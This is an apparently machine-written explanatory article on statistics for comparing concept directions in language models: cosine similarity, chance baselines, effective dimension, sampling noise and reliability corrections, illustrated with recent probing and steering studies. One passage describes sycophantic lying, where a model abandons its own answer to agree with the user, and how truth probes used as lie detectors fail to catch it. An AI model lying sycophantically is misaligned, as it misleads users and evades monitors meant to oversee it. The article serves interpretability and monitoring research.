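# Measuring whether a concept direction stays the same: cosine similarity, principal angles and representational similarity

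## What is a concept direction, and what would it mean for it to stay the same?

A concept direction is a vector that tracks or controls a human concept inside a neural network. Researchers have reported such vectors for truth, refusal, sentiment and many other concepts in large language models, the systems behind chatbots. They use these vectors to monitor a model, for instance to flag harmful requests, and to change what it writes.

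Beyond claiming that a concept direction exists, papers in this field often claim that one direction serves the whole network, or that two contexts use different directions. The evidence is usually a similarity score, and which claim a score of 0.3 or 0.9 supports depends on what "the same direction" means. The phrase has at least three meanings, and papers do not always specify which one they mean.

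### Activations, layers and positions

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It turns each token into a vector and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. In a transformer, the type of network behind most current language models, each layer computes an update for every token position, partly from the vectors at earlier positions, and adds it to the vector already there. The vector that accumulates these updates at a position is called the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts this vector into a probability for every possible next token.

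An activation is the vector of d numbers that the model computes at one layer and one token position for one input. The model's width, d, is the same at every layer. Meta's Llama 2-7B-Chat has 32 layers and a width of 4,096, so a 20-token prompt produces 640 activations, each a point in 4,096-dimensional space.

*The Concept Allocation Zone* (2026) follows a common description of the residual stream as a shared channel to which every layer contributes. Because layers add to the stream rather than replace it, we have some reason to expect a direction to persist from one layer to the next. This is not guaranteed, because a later layer can cancel or swamp what an earlier one added. And although the stream has the same width at every layer, its seventh coordinate may not play the same role at layer 5 as at layer 25.

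### Two ways of getting a direction

Finding a direction takes two sets of texts, one with the concept and one without. XSTest, a collection of 450 prompts, contrasts harmful requests, such as "How can I kill a person?", with harmless ones that use the same alarming words, such as "How can I kill a Python process?". *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) runs these prompts through several models and averages the activations over the last eight tokens of each prompt, giving one vector for each prompt at each layer.

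The simplest way to find a concept direction is to take the mean activation on texts with the concept and subtract the mean on texts without it. The result is called the difference-of-means direction, written δ. For example, suppose the concept is harmfulness and activations have only three coordinates. If the mean activation is (3, 1, 2) on harmful prompts and (1, 0, 0) on harmless ones, then δ is (2, 1, 2).

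The other common method is to train a probe, a linear classifier that predicts the label from the activation. A logistic-regression probe has a weight vector w and an offset b, and gives an activation x the score w · x + b, where the dot product w · x multiplies the two vectors coordinate by coordinate and sums the results. The formula 1 / (1 + e^(−score)) turns the score into a probability, so a score of zero gives a probability of one half. Training adjusts w and b to make the probabilities fit the labels as well as possible, usually with a penalty on large weights. The trained w is the concept direction, and only the part of an activation that lies along it affects the score. The two methods generally give similar but not identical directions. In *Beyond Fixed Directions* (2026), the cosine between them averages about 0.85.

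Researchers mostly measure how well a direction separates the two classes by the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen positive example scores above a randomly chosen negative one. Suppose two harmful prompts score 3 and 1 and two harmless ones score 2 and 0. The harmful prompt scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5, and a value below 0.5 means that negative examples tend to score higher than positive ones. Calculating the AUROC doesn't require a threshold, so a probe with a high AUROC may still need a new threshold before anyone can use it as a filter.

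The d × d covariance matrix Σ describes the spread of the activations. Its diagonal holds the variance of each coordinate, and the entry in row i and column j measures how coordinates i and j vary together. For a direction u of length 1, uᵀΣu is the variance of the activations along u. In practice, this variance is very uneven across directions. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) reports an effective number of dimensions below 100 for its data, in a space of 8,192. Two probes can therefore differ a good deal along the many directions where the activations hardly vary and still give nearly the same scores.

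Researchers can also use a direction to change a model's output. They add a steering vector s to the activations while the model runs, replacing each activation a at a chosen layer with a + λs, where λ sets the strength. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) computes such vectors for 36 behaviours of Llama 2-7B-Chat. For one of these behaviours, a preference for quick rewards, the model gets questions such as whether to take 10 dollars now or 100 dollars in a week, each once with the impatient answer filled in and once with the patient one. The steering vector is the difference between the two activations at layer 13, averaged over 250 such pairs, which makes it a difference of means. Adding it while the model answers new questions should make the impatient answer more likely.

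### Cosine similarity

The usual way to compare two directions is the cosine similarity, the dot product divided by the product of the lengths:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

The dot product of δ = (2, 1, 2) from above and a probe's weights w = (1, 2, 2) is 2 + 2 + 4 = 8. Each vector has length √(4 + 4 + 1) = 3, so the cosine is 8/(3 × 3) = 8/9, or about 0.89. Doubling δ would double both the dot product and the length of δ, leaving the cosine unchanged, so the cosine compares only orientation.

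The inverse cosine (arccos on a calculator) converts the score to an angle, here about 27°. A cosine of 1 corresponds to 0°, 0 to 90° and −1 to 180°. The angle does not change evenly with the cosine, so 0.9 is already 26° and 0.5 is 60°, two thirds of the way to perpendicular. In a space of thousands of dimensions, two unrelated random directions are almost always close to 90° apart, so directions 60° apart are not necessarily far apart.

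The sign of the cosine also matters. Reversing w to (−1, −2, −2) changes the cosine to −0.89 and the angle to 153°. The two vectors then lie along nearly the same line but point in opposite directions, so a high score on one means a low score on the other. This can reflect something about the model, but it also happens when someone subtracts the means in the other order, so it is worth checking the labels first.

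### Three things "the same direction" can mean

The simplest claim is that the direction has the same coordinates in both places, so the list of numbers found at layer 30 matches the list found at layer 50 except for overall scale. Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, give an example in which this is roughly true over part of a network. They had Gemma-3-27B, an open model from Google, choose between pairs of tasks, turned the choices into a preference score for each task, and trained linear probes at 20 layers to predict that score. Between layers 29 and 59, any two probes have a cosine similarity of at least 0.5, and neighbouring ones reach 0.8 or more. The probes from layers 2 to 17 are nearly perpendicular to this later group, but the layer 2 probe already predicts preferences with a correlation of about 0.6, so the information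 was available early on in different coordinates.

A weaker claim is that the direction is the same after a fixed map between the two spaces. Suppose a later layer contained the same numbers as an earlier one, each shifted by one coordinate. The direction (1, 0, 0) would become (0, 1, 0), and the cosine similarity between them would be 0, even though the concept's relation to other concepts had not changed. Formally, the claim is that one matrix M satisfies v′ ≈ Mv for many concepts at once, where v is a concept's direction in the first space and v′ is its direction in the second. The map must fit many concepts because some rotation carries any single direction onto any other, so a map fitted to one concept would not show that its direction had stayed the same.

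Gangloff (2026), in *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure*, tested the claim on difference-of-means vectors for mathematical concepts such as ring, metric space and induction. He fitted a single linear map between two layers, preserving lengths and angles, on three quarters of the concepts and used it to predict the vectors of the rest. For layers four apart, the predicted vectors had cosines of 0.79 to 0.91 with the true ones, across four models. Without the map, the cosines were only 0.58 to 0.79. Much of the change was therefore a movement of the whole space. Vectors built from random batches of texts changed just as much from layer to layer, which supports this conclusion. Gangloff notes that the figures may be somewhat too high, because the vectors at every layer were built from the same texts and share their chance quirks.

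Comparing directions between models of different width requires a map between their spaces, because cosine similarity is undefined for a vector with 4,096 entries and one with 5,120. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) describes a way to fit such a map on neutral text without concept labels, and *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis* (2025) uses a learned map to transfer steering vectors from a small model to a larger one.

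The remaining claim is that two directions are equivalent in use, which means that they detect the concept equally well, or that adding them changes the output in the same way, even if their coordinates differ. Tsatsos trained probes for harmful requests on four base models, which had only been through their initial training on text, and applied each probe unchanged to two successors made by training that base model further. The difference-of-means direction between safe and unsafe prompts had turned by 17° to 35° in the successors. The old probes' AUROC was between 0.88 and 0.93 on the base models and changed by −0.011 to +0.027 on the successors. The probes therefore detected unsafe prompts in that collection about as well as before, even though the direction's coordinates had changed noticeably.

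Braun found that steering vectors pointing in different directions can also have similar average effects on a model's output. He built vectors for each behaviour from seven styles of prompt, some with added instructions or worked examples. Cosine similarities between vectors for the same behaviour ranged from 0.07 to 0.86, yet no style clearly steered better than the others on average. However, two vectors with similar overall effects often shifted different individual answers.

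A direction can also predict a model's choices without changing them much when used for steering. Gilg and colleagues found that their preference probe predicted choices slightly better on Qwen-3.5-122B than on the much smaller Gemma, but steering with it barely shifted Qwen's choices. This was a small pilot with ten pairs of tasks.

If a direction keeps the same coordinates, it trivially also stays the same after a map, since that map can be the identity. But it does not necessarily keep the same effect on the model. In Gemma, the preference direction is stable in the late layers, but steering with it is effective mainly between layers 17 and 26, and most of the stable layers come after those.

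### Why the difference matters in practice

Someone who has trained a probe at one layer may want to use it at another layer, or on the next version of the model, without collecting labels again. This will probably work if the concept's direction has the same coordinates in both places. If the directions match only after a map is applied, the probe has to be translated with that map first, and without it the probe can fail even though the concept is still readable. Directions can change a lot between layers. *Geometric Evolution Maps* (2026) compared each concept's direction at the layer where it starts to form with its direction once formed, over 493 combinations of concept and model, and found a mean cosine of 0.285, or about 73°. Gilg and colleagues found that preference probes from Gemma's early layers predict poorly when applied to late layers, while probes from the late layers are nearly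 interchangeable.

An auditor might also make the opposite mistake, seeing a 35° rotation between a model and its successor and throwing away a probe that still worked. Tsatsos concludes that measuring transfer directly is better than inferring it from the angle, and that seems right to me for a monitoring tool.

A change in the kind of text raises the same problem within a single layer. Ying and colleagues trained probes on five kinds of true and false statements (definitional, empirical, logical, fictional and ethical) in Llama-3.3-70B. Each probe worked well on the other four kinds, but on sycophantic lying, where the model abandons its own answer to agree with the user, the probes' AUROC fell to about 0.55, where 0.5 is chance. A probe trained on statements made under an instruction to be dishonest scored about 0.28 on the ordinary statements, so it ranked true and false largely in reverse.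 A developer who took the first result as proof of a single truth direction and used one of those probes as a lie detector would have had little success detecting sycophantic lies.

A failed transfer also doesn't show that the model has lost the concept. Ying and colleagues recovered high scores on every kind of text by training one probe on all of them together. *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (2026) similarly reports that probes that predict whether a model's answer is correct get worse on unfamiliar kinds of task, but that a new probe trained on those tasks does well. Such shifts are routine in deployed systems. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), which studies probes for Google's models, reports that probes perform worse on long inputs and conversations of several turns.

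### Which measurement addresses which claim

If staying the same means keeping the same coordinates, cosine similarity can compare two single directions. Principal angles, an ordered list of angles between two subspaces, extend the comparison to concepts that occupy several dimensions.

The direct way to test whether a concept direction stays the same after a map between two spaces is to fit the map on some data and check it on concepts left out of the fit. Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) finds the most correlated linear readouts of two sets of activations. Centered kernel alignment (CKA) scores from 0 to 1 how alike two layers are in their pairwise similarities between inputs. Both compare whole layers rather than individual concepts. *Off-Axis, On Purpose* (2026) points out that rotating the space changes neither measure, while other invertible linear changes can change CKA but not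 CCA.

Some methods measure whether a direction functions the same way in a new setting. Probe transfer applies a probe there unchanged and records its AUROC. The Mahalanobis cosine, which weights the dot product by the covariance matrix Σ, is meant to predict that result from the probe weights. Intervention tests add a direction to the activations, or remove it, and measure how the output changes.

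## How large a cosine would two unrelated directions show by chance?

A cosine similarity of 0.15 between a truth direction and a refusal direction might mean that the two concepts share something in the model, or it might be what almost any two directions from that model would give. To tell these cases apart, we need a null baseline, which is the distribution of the score when the two directions are unrelated. The typical size of a chance cosine ranges from under 0.02 to over 0.3, depending on how we define "unrelated".

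### Two random directions

The simplest baseline is the cosine between two independent random vectors of length 1 in d dimensions. Each vector is equally likely to point in any direction, so we can rotate the space until the first vector lies along the first axis. The cosine is then the first coordinate of the second vector. Its distribution is symmetric around 0, so its mean is 0. The squares of all d coordinates add to 1, so each square averages 1/d, and the standard deviation of the cosine is 1/√d.

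For d = 4,096, the width of Llama 2-7B-Chat, the standard deviation of the cosine is 1/64, or about 0.016. The angle between two random directions therefore typically differs from 90° by about 0.9°. *Measuring Collective Semantic Change in Populations of Language Model Agents* (2026) does the same calculation for a 384-dimensional space, where the standard deviation is 0.051, or 2.9°.

*Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (2026) gives the density of the cosine z in d dimensions as proportional to (1 − z²)^((d−3)/2). In three dimensions the exponent is zero, so all cosines from −1 to 1 are equally likely. The cosine of 8/9 in the earlier three-coordinate example would be unremarkable, because one random pair in nine has a cosine at least that large in absolute value. In high dimensions the density is close to a normal curve, e^(−dz²/2), and 99.7%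 of random pairs fall within three standard deviations of zero, which is between −0.047 and 0.047 at d = 4,096.

Nguyen, Cox and colleagues (2026) use this baseline in *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*. They built steering vectors to make models admit when a hint planted in the prompt had influenced them, and compared the vectors for different kinds of hint. Their models have widths from 2,560 to 4,096, and they treat any cosine above 0.05 in absolute value as more than three standard deviations from chance, although at a width of 2,560 it is only about 2.5. They describe one vector in Gemma-3 12B as unaligned with the other three, even though its cosines with them are −0.13, −0.15 and −0.20, all at least eight standard deviations from zero. So in practice they required more than a departure from the random baseline before calling vectors aligned,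 which I think was sensible.

### Searching and the number of draws

A researcher who computes many cosines and reports the largest needs a higher threshold. For one random pair, the probability of a cosine larger than t in size is at most about 2e^(−dt²/2). Among M pairs, the expected number beyond t is therefore at most 2M e^(−dt²/2). Setting this to 1 and solving for t gives a rough size for the largest cosine:

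t ≈ √(2 ln(2M) / d)

A model with 32 layers has 32 × 31 / 2 = 496 pairs of layers. At d = 4,096 the formula gives √(13.8 / 4,096), or about 0.06. This is slightly high, since the largest of 496 random cosines is typically about 0.05. The threshold grows slowly with the number of comparisons, reaching only about 0.08 for half a million pairs.

Another common remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. *Do vision models know that three is three?* (2026) applies it when testing whether directions for concepts such as number agree across pairs of image datasets.

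The number of random draws also limits how small a p-value can be. With B draws, the minimum is 1/(B + 1), reached when the real result beats every draw. *Geometric Evolution Maps* used ten random directions for each combination of concept and model, so no single combination could have a p-value below 1/11, or about 0.09. In *SteerCheck*, Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026) found that 100 draws were too few to test against three baselines at a threshold of 0.01, so they increased the number to 320.

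### Why directions from real activations overlap more

The random baseline assumes that a concept direction is equally likely to point anywhere in the d dimensions, which isn't true of directions computed from activations. If we split a set of texts into two groups at random, the difference-of-means direction between them represents no concept, but it still tends to lie where activations vary a lot, because the two group means differ most by chance in those dimensions. With enough texts, this direction behaves like a draw from a normal distribution whose covariance is proportional to the data's covariance Σ.

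Let x and y be two independent draws of this kind, and let λ₁, …, λ_d be the variances along the principal axes of Σ (its eigenvalues). Along axis i, the product xᵢyᵢ has mean 0 and variance λᵢ². Adding these up, the dot product x · y has variance λ₁² + … + λ_d², which is tr Σ². The squared length of each vector averages λ₁ + … + λ_d, which is tr Σ, so the product of the two lengths is also about tr Σ. Dividing gives

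standard deviation of the cosine ≈ √(tr Σ²) / tr Σ = 1/√D, where D = (tr Σ)² / tr Σ²

D is the participation ratio, a measure of effective dimension. It equals k when the variance is equal along k axes and zero along the rest, so equal variance along all d axes gives D = d, the random baseline. The approximation is good when D is large but rough when D is around 10 or less, because the vectors' lengths then vary a lot from draw to draw.

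With an effective dimension of 100, chance cosines have a standard deviation of 0.1. The data of Ying and colleagues had an effective dimension below 100, so chance cosines there should vary at least this much, if their figure is close to the participation ratio. The random baseline, which uses the full width of 8,192, gives a standard deviation of 0.011. A cosine of 0.1 is nine standard deviations from zero under that baseline, but at most one under the more realistic baseline. The search correction grows in proportion, so the largest of 496 chance cosines would be about 0.37.

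Effective dimension also depends on token position. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts*, measured it at the control token just before the model's answer, where many papers extract refusal directions. It was 14.7 in OLMo-3-7B, 10.2 in Llama-3.1-8B and 8.6 in Qwen2.5-7B. At the last token of the request, it ranged from 42 to 97 in the same layers. For Llama, the standard deviation of a chance cosine would be about 0.31 at the control token and 0.10 at the end of the request.

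In *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, Zhong and Li (2026) compared a refusal direction, a compliant-persona direction and a direction for the model's default assistant character in the chat versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. The cosines between these directions were between 0.06 and 0.28 in size, while their cosines with a single random vector were below 0.045. Zhong and Li conclude that the larger values are not noise. But they read the persona and refusal directions at the last token of the prompt. If the effective dimension at their layer is similar to what Reblitz-Richardson found, cosines between unrelated directions have a standard deviation of about 0.3, and all the values they report are within the range expected by chance. The paper's main claim, that the persona direction controls whether the model refuses, is based on interventions and doesn't depend on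 this comparison.

### A ladder of baselines

There are at least four ways to construct unrelated directions, each of which keeps more of the structure of real ones than the last.

| Baseline | How to construct it | What a cosine well above it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Random vectors | Choose directions uniformly from all d dimensions | The overlap is what any two vectors of this width would show |
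| Covariance-matched vectors | Draw from a normal distribution with the data's covariance Σ | The overlap arises only because both directions lie where activations vary most |
| Shuffled labels | Reassign the concept labels at random and recompute the direction | The texts and the method would give this overlap whatever the labels |
| Unrelated real concepts | Compute directions for other concepts from similar texts | Most pairs of concepts overlap this much |

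Random directions are such a weak baseline that we learn little from how far a concept's direction beats them. When *Geometric Evolution Maps* removed a concept's direction from the activations, the separation between texts with and without the concept fell by 66% on average, about 2,550 times the median effect of removing a random direction. But in a space of d dimensions, the expected squared cosine between a random direction and the concept's direction is 1/d, so a ratio in the thousands is unsurprising for a model with thousands of dimensions. The paper notes that this baseline "measures dimensionality rather than concept structure".

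**Covariance-matched vectors** are random vectors with the same covariance as a model's activations, and their cosines can be used to check the 1/√D estimate. Reblitz-Richardson drew such vectors for three models, using activations from ordinary text positions. For OLMo-3, the 95th percentile of the cosines was 0.26, close to the 0.25 predicted from its effective dimension of 43 (a standard deviation of 0.15). The 95th percentile was 0.90 for Llama and 0.995 for Qwen, which no realistic pair of distinct concepts could exceed. These values are so high because a single coordinate holds 32% of the variance in Llama and 59% in Qwen, so nearly all the random vectors point along it. Dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation raised the effective dimension from 1.5 to 89 in Llama and from 1.0 to 39 in Qwen, which makes the test usable again. The concept directions have to be recomputed in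 the rescaled space too.

This baseline depends on an accurate estimate of Σ. With n texts, the estimated effective dimension cannot exceed n − 1, so a small sample can make chance cosines look larger than they are. Pulling the estimate toward equal variance in all directions, a common fix for small samples, can make them look smaller than they are. *Matched-null testing of word embedding geometry* (2026) notes that the simulated data then come out more evenly spread than the real data. *Do vision models know that three is three?* avoids estimating Σ by using the differences between randomly paired real images as its baseline, which keeps the covariance without assuming a normal distribution.

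The covariance-matched baseline suits difference-of-means directions. Probe weights need a separate baseline, because training can put large weights on dimensions where the activations hardly vary. Retraining the probe on shuffled labels is a simple way to get one.

**Shuffling the labels** keeps the texts and the method the same and breaks only the link between text and concept. Some papers instead shuffle each coordinate separately across texts, which keeps each coordinate's distribution but removes the correlations between coordinates. That makes chance cosines too small. At OLMo-3's control token, the effective dimension is less than 7% of what it would be after such a shuffle, so the shuffle would give chance cosines a standard deviation of about 0.07 instead of about 0.26.

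Luo and colleagues measured a less obvious weakness of shuffling labels. They took 128 pairs of activations from Qwen3-14B, each contrasting a sycophantic response with a non-sycophantic one, and averaged the differences dᵢ to get a steering vector. They then generated 320 directions for each of three baselines and computed their cosines with the real vector. The standard deviation was 0.014 for random vectors, as the model's width predicts, and 0.338 for random directions within the eight dimensions of greatest variance. If the real vector lay entirely within those eight dimensions, the second figure would be 1/√8, or 0.354, so almost all of the vector must lie there.

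For the third baseline they flipped the sign of each pair's difference at random before averaging, which amounts to shuffling the labels within pairs. The standard deviation rose to 0.577, and a quarter of the shuffled directions had a cosine above 0.5 with the real one. To see why, let u be the real direction, scaled to length 1. The component of the shuffled average along u has a standard deviation of rms(dᵢ · u)/√n, where rms is the root mean square over the n pairs. The length of the shuffled average is about rms(‖dᵢ‖)/√n. In the ratio √n cancels:

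standard deviation of the cosine ≈ rms(dᵢ · u) / rms(‖dᵢ‖)

If the individual differences mostly point along the same line, flipping some of them leaves an average that still points along that line, in one direction or the other. Collecting more pairs does not change this. The formula predicts a standard deviation of 0.606 here, close to the measured 0.577. Across 21 combinations of dataset, model and layer, the standard deviation was never below 0.44.

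This changed the outcome of their steering test. The real vector shifted the model's answers more than any of the 320 random vectors or the 320 vectors from the eight-dimensional space. But four sign-flipped vectors shifted them even more, which was enough for the real vector to fail the preset threshold. All four had cosines above 0.8 with the real vector, so they pointed in much the same direction. Luo and colleagues recommend publishing the cosines between shuffled and real directions alongside the shuffled test, though they don't conclude that the test is invalid. The same advice seems sensible when using shuffled labels to judge how similar two concepts are.

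### Directions for unrelated concepts

The most demanding baseline uses the directions of other real concepts. In *From Stories to Features*, Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues (2026) make this possible with 1,036 pairs of opposites relevant to AI safety, such as honesty and deception. They had language models write matched stories for each pair, then computed a difference-of-means direction for it.

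In Qwen3-8B, the direction for warmth versus coldness had a median cosine of 0.163 with the other 1,035 concept directions. That is about ten standard deviations above the mean for random directions in 4,096 dimensions, so a cutoff of three standard deviations would count more than half of the collection as related to warmth. The closest match was empathy versus indifference, at 0.943, followed by emotional availability versus withdrawal at 0.887 and care versus harm at 0.850. The values decline gradually from there, with no gap that would separate related concepts from unrelated ones.

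We can estimate the typical size of a cosine across the whole collection from the participation ratio of the 1,036 directions themselves, which was 10.3 at layer 25 with each direction scaled to length 1. For vectors of equal length, the reciprocal of this ratio equals the mean squared cosine over all pairs, including each vector paired with itself, which hardly affects the result here. The root mean square cosine is therefore √(1/10.3), or about 0.31, roughly twenty times the random baseline. The average cosine in randomly chosen sets of concepts is much lower, about 0.07, because positive and negative values largely cancel.

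Much of this overlap comes from a dimension that runs roughly from good to bad. It accounts for more of the variation between the directions than any other dimension, 23% to 25% in the three models tested. Earning trust, collaboration and mutual respect lie towards the good end, and breaking trust, sabotage and exploitation lie towards the bad end. Two directions can therefore have a cosine of 0.3 simply because each contrasts something desirable with something undesirable.

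The right comparison set depends on the claim. These concepts were chosen for their relevance to AI safety, and many are moral or social. I expect a collection that included verb tense and colour would have smaller typical cosines, which a given cosine would more easily exceed. If the claim is that honesty and fairness share a direction for reasons beyond both being good, other desirable traits are a better baseline than a mixed collection.

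The same idea would help with comparisons across kinds of data. Zeng, Subramani and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation*, computed steering vectors separately from text and from images in models that generate both. In one model, the text and image vectors had cosines of 0.14 to 0.60 for five of eight concepts, against a random baseline of ±0.03. The cosine for happy versus sad was 0.47. Comparing the text vector for happiness with the image vector for cleanness would show how much of that 0.47 is specific to happiness.

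### Overlap is not identity

A cosine above every baseline shows only that two directions overlap more than expected. The squared cosine is the share of one vector's squared length that lies along the other, which is 0.25% for a cosine of 0.05 and 9% for a cosine of 0.3. Zhong and Li can therefore consistently describe directions as approximately orthogonal and their cosines as distinct from noise.

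A low cosine also needs to be compared with chance. Reblitz-Richardson found a cosine of no more than 0.10 between the refusal and moral-judgement directions at OLMo-3's control token, where the 95th percentile for chance was 0.41, and interpreted this as active separation. But in a space with so few effective dimensions, about a third of unrelated pairs would be at least that close to perpendicular. The two directions may therefore be unrelated, and the result doesn't show that the model actively separates them.

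The directions for warmth and empathy have a cosine of 0.943, far above any chance baseline, but they are still different directions. Scherbakov and colleagues compared the gap between each concept and its nearest neighbour with the error in estimating the concept's direction. The gap was more than 2.4 times the error for every concept in all three models. Deciding whether two directions are the same requires knowing how closely two estimates of a single direction would agree, which a baseline for unrelated directions doesn't measure.

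## How far do sampling noise and the choice of estimator move the cosine?

Two researchers who look for the same concept at the same layer of the same model will get different directions if they use different texts. The cosine between their directions is therefore below 1 even though the concept hasn't changed, and with small samples it can be 0.3 or less. Subtracting the same baseline from two concepts raises the cosine between their directions, while computing two directions with different formulas usually lowers it.

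### How noise lowers the cosine

Suppose we compute a difference-of-means direction from n texts with the concept and n texts without it. Let δ be the difference we would get from unlimited texts, and let Σ be the covariance of the activations within each class. The mean of n activations differs from the true class mean by a random error whose average squared length is tr(Σ)/n, where tr(Σ) is the variance summed over all coordinates. When we subtract one mean from the other, the average squared lengths of their errors add, so our estimate is δ + e, where the noise e has an average squared length of 2 tr(Σ)/n.

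A second estimate from fresh texts is δ + e′. If the noise is spread over many dimensions, e and e′ are nearly perpendicular to each other and to δ. The dot product of the two estimates is then about ‖δ‖², while the squared length of each is about ‖δ‖² + 2 tr(Σ)/n. Their expected cosine, the reliability r, is

r ≈ ‖δ‖² / (‖δ‖² + 2 tr(Σ)/n)

For example, let ‖δ‖² = 1 and tr(Σ) = 100. With 100 texts per class, the noise term is 2 and r is 1/3, so two estimates of the same direction are typically 71° apart. With 1,000 texts per class, the noise term is 0.2 and r is 0.83, which corresponds to an angle of 34°. Raising r to 0.98 takes 10,000 texts per class. Each estimate is closer to the true direction than to the other estimate, because the true direction has no noise. Its cosine with δ is about √r, which is 0.58 for 100 texts per class and 0.91 for 1,000.

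The story collection of Scherbakov and colleagues can be used to test this formula. They computed two vectors for each of their 1,036 concept pairs from separate samples of 8 stories per side, and the median cosine was 0.39 to 0.47, depending on the model. In the formula, the signal-to-noise ratio r/(1 − r) is proportional to n, so it should be 16 times as large with 128 stories per side. This gives a cosine of 0.91 to 0.93, the same range they measured.

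For 500 stories per side, the formula predicts a cosine of about 0.98, but two halves of the full collection agreed at 0.994 to 0.995, with only about a quarter of the noise the small samples would suggest. Pairing probably explains the gap. The small samples drew the two sides independently, whereas the halves kept each story with its counterpart about the opposite concept, which has the same setup and characters. Anything the paired stories share cancels when one side is subtracted from the other.

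The vectors from 8 stories separated new stories fairly well, with a median AUROC of 0.81 to 0.93. Their cosine with the true direction was about 0.65, so projecting onto them kept about two thirds of the distance between the class means. A probe can therefore work well with far fewer stories than it needs for its direction to be accurate enough to compare with another.

Some concepts also need far more data than others. Truthfulness versus lying and loyalty versus betrayal were among the slowest 5% to stabilise in all three models. Scherbakov and colleagues found that a pair tends to stabilise more slowly when its two sides use similar words. A truth direction may therefore seem to change more between contexts than a direction for, say, leadership style, only because its estimates are noisier.

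### Agreement among individual examples

When examples come in pairs, each pair gives its own difference vector, and the direction is the average of these. The typical cosine c between the differences from two separate pairs is roughly the reliability of a single pair. The Spearman–Brown formula, which psychologists developed for test scores, gives the reliability of an average over n pairs:

rₙ = nc / (1 + (n − 1)c)

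If the typical cosine c between difference vectors from individual pairs is 0.1, those vectors are about 84° apart, but averages over 100 pairs have a reliability of 0.92. If c is 0.01, averages over 100 pairs have a reliability of only 0.50.

Braun measured this agreement for the 36 behaviours in his study as the cosine between each difference and the steering vector. The differences agreed well for the behaviours that were easiest to steer, but for the hardest ones many were nearly perpendicular to the steering vector. The vectors for easily steered behaviours also stabilised with fewer pairs, as the formula predicts.

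Braun tested how many pairs a steering vector needs by comparing vectors from subsets of up to 150 pairs with a reference vector from 500 pairs. For most behaviours, the cosine was above 0.9 with 100 pairs and above 0.95 with 150. These cosines are higher than those between vectors from two separate samples would be, because the reference is less noisy and includes the subsets' pairs. A cosine of 0.9 with the reference at 100 pairs corresponds to about 0.76 between vectors from two separate sets of 100.

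### Measuring reliability by splitting the data

In practice we don't know δ, but we can estimate the reliability by splitting the texts of each class into two random halves, computing the direction in each half and taking the cosine. Each half has only n/2 texts per class, so this split-half cosine is too low for the full sample. The Spearman–Brown formula with n = 2 corrects for this:

r_full = 2 r_half / (1 + r_half)

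In the earlier example with 100 texts per class, each half has 50 per class, and the expected split-half cosine is 0.2. The formula then correctly gives 0.4/1.2 = 1/3.

A single split can be misleading because the overlap between the two halves' noise alone gives the split-half cosine a standard deviation of about (1 − r_half)/√D, where D is the effective dimension of the noise. With r_half = 0.2 and D = 10, that is 0.25, so the measured value could easily be negative. Neuroscientists use the same calculation to find the best score that a model of noisy brain recordings could reach. *Accuracy of Noise Ceiling Estimators for Brain Scores* (2026) describes the usual procedure, which averages the corrected value over many splits and replaces a negative average with zero. Averaging removes the variation due to the choice of split, but not the variation due to the original sample.

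Liu, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models*, used a split-half cosine as the ceiling for a comparison between two directions. They gave four models the records of 768 patients and asked whether each patient's risk of diabetes was high or low. The prompt also said how many times worse a missed case was than a false alarm, or the reverse. For each type of error, they computed a direction by taking the difference between the mean activations when that error was 20 times worse than the other and when it was 2 times worse. Making missed cases worse should push the model towards "high", and making false alarms worse should push it towards "low". If the two directions match, the model is probably responding to the larger number regardless of which error it applies to.

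In Llama-3.1-70B, the cosine between the two directions was close to the split-half ceiling in the first 30 layers and then fell to about 0.8. Liu and colleagues conclude that the directions are indistinguishable in the early layers and partly separate later. But they computed the ceiling from half as many patients as they used for the cosine, apparently without the Spearman–Brown correction, which makes the ceiling slightly too low. Both directions also come from the same patients, so they may share some noise, which would raise the cosine. These problems could have hidden small differences in the early layers, but neither would explain the later drop.

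A ceiling of this kind also helps to interpret the cosines of 0.07 to 0.86 between steering vectors from seven styles of prompt. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues, 2025), from the same project as Braun's thesis, reports that vectors from repeated samples of 200 to 500 examples in the same style have cosines above 0.99 with each other. That may be a little high, since each dataset has only 1,000 examples and large samples overlap, but noise clearly can't explain cosines as low as 0.07. With samples of 5 to 30 examples, vectors from a single style varied so much that the differences between styles could not be distinguished from noise.

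Much of the difference between prompt styles comes from where the researchers read the activations. When the prompt already includes the answer, they read the activation at the answer. Otherwise, they read it just before the model answers. The directions from three similar styles that include the answer had pairwise cosines of 0.61 to 0.86.

A split-half test captures only variation from sources that differ between the halves. Scherbakov and colleagues had two language models write the stories, and for the typical concept, vectors from one model's stories had a cosine of only about 0.87 with vectors from the other's. Random halves of the mixed collection had a cosine of 0.994 because each half contained stories by both models. More stories from the same two models would not bring 0.87 much closer to 1. The choice of speakers can matter in the same way. In *Steering Follows Geometry, Not Labels*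 (2026), anger directions from two separate groups of speakers had a cosine of 0.65, barely above the 0.60 between anger and surprise.

### Correcting the cosine between two concepts

Noise also lowers the cosine between directions for two different concepts, A and B. If their errors are independent, the expected dot product is the same as without noise, but both vectors are longer. The true squared length is a fraction r_A or r_B of the measured one, so

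observed cosine ≈ true cosine × √(r_A r_B)

Dividing the observed cosine by √(r_A r_B), where r_A and r_B are the two reliabilities, gives an estimate of the true cosine. If both reliabilities are 1/3, an observed cosine of 0.2 gives an estimate of 0.6. Charles Spearman introduced this correction for correlations in 1904.

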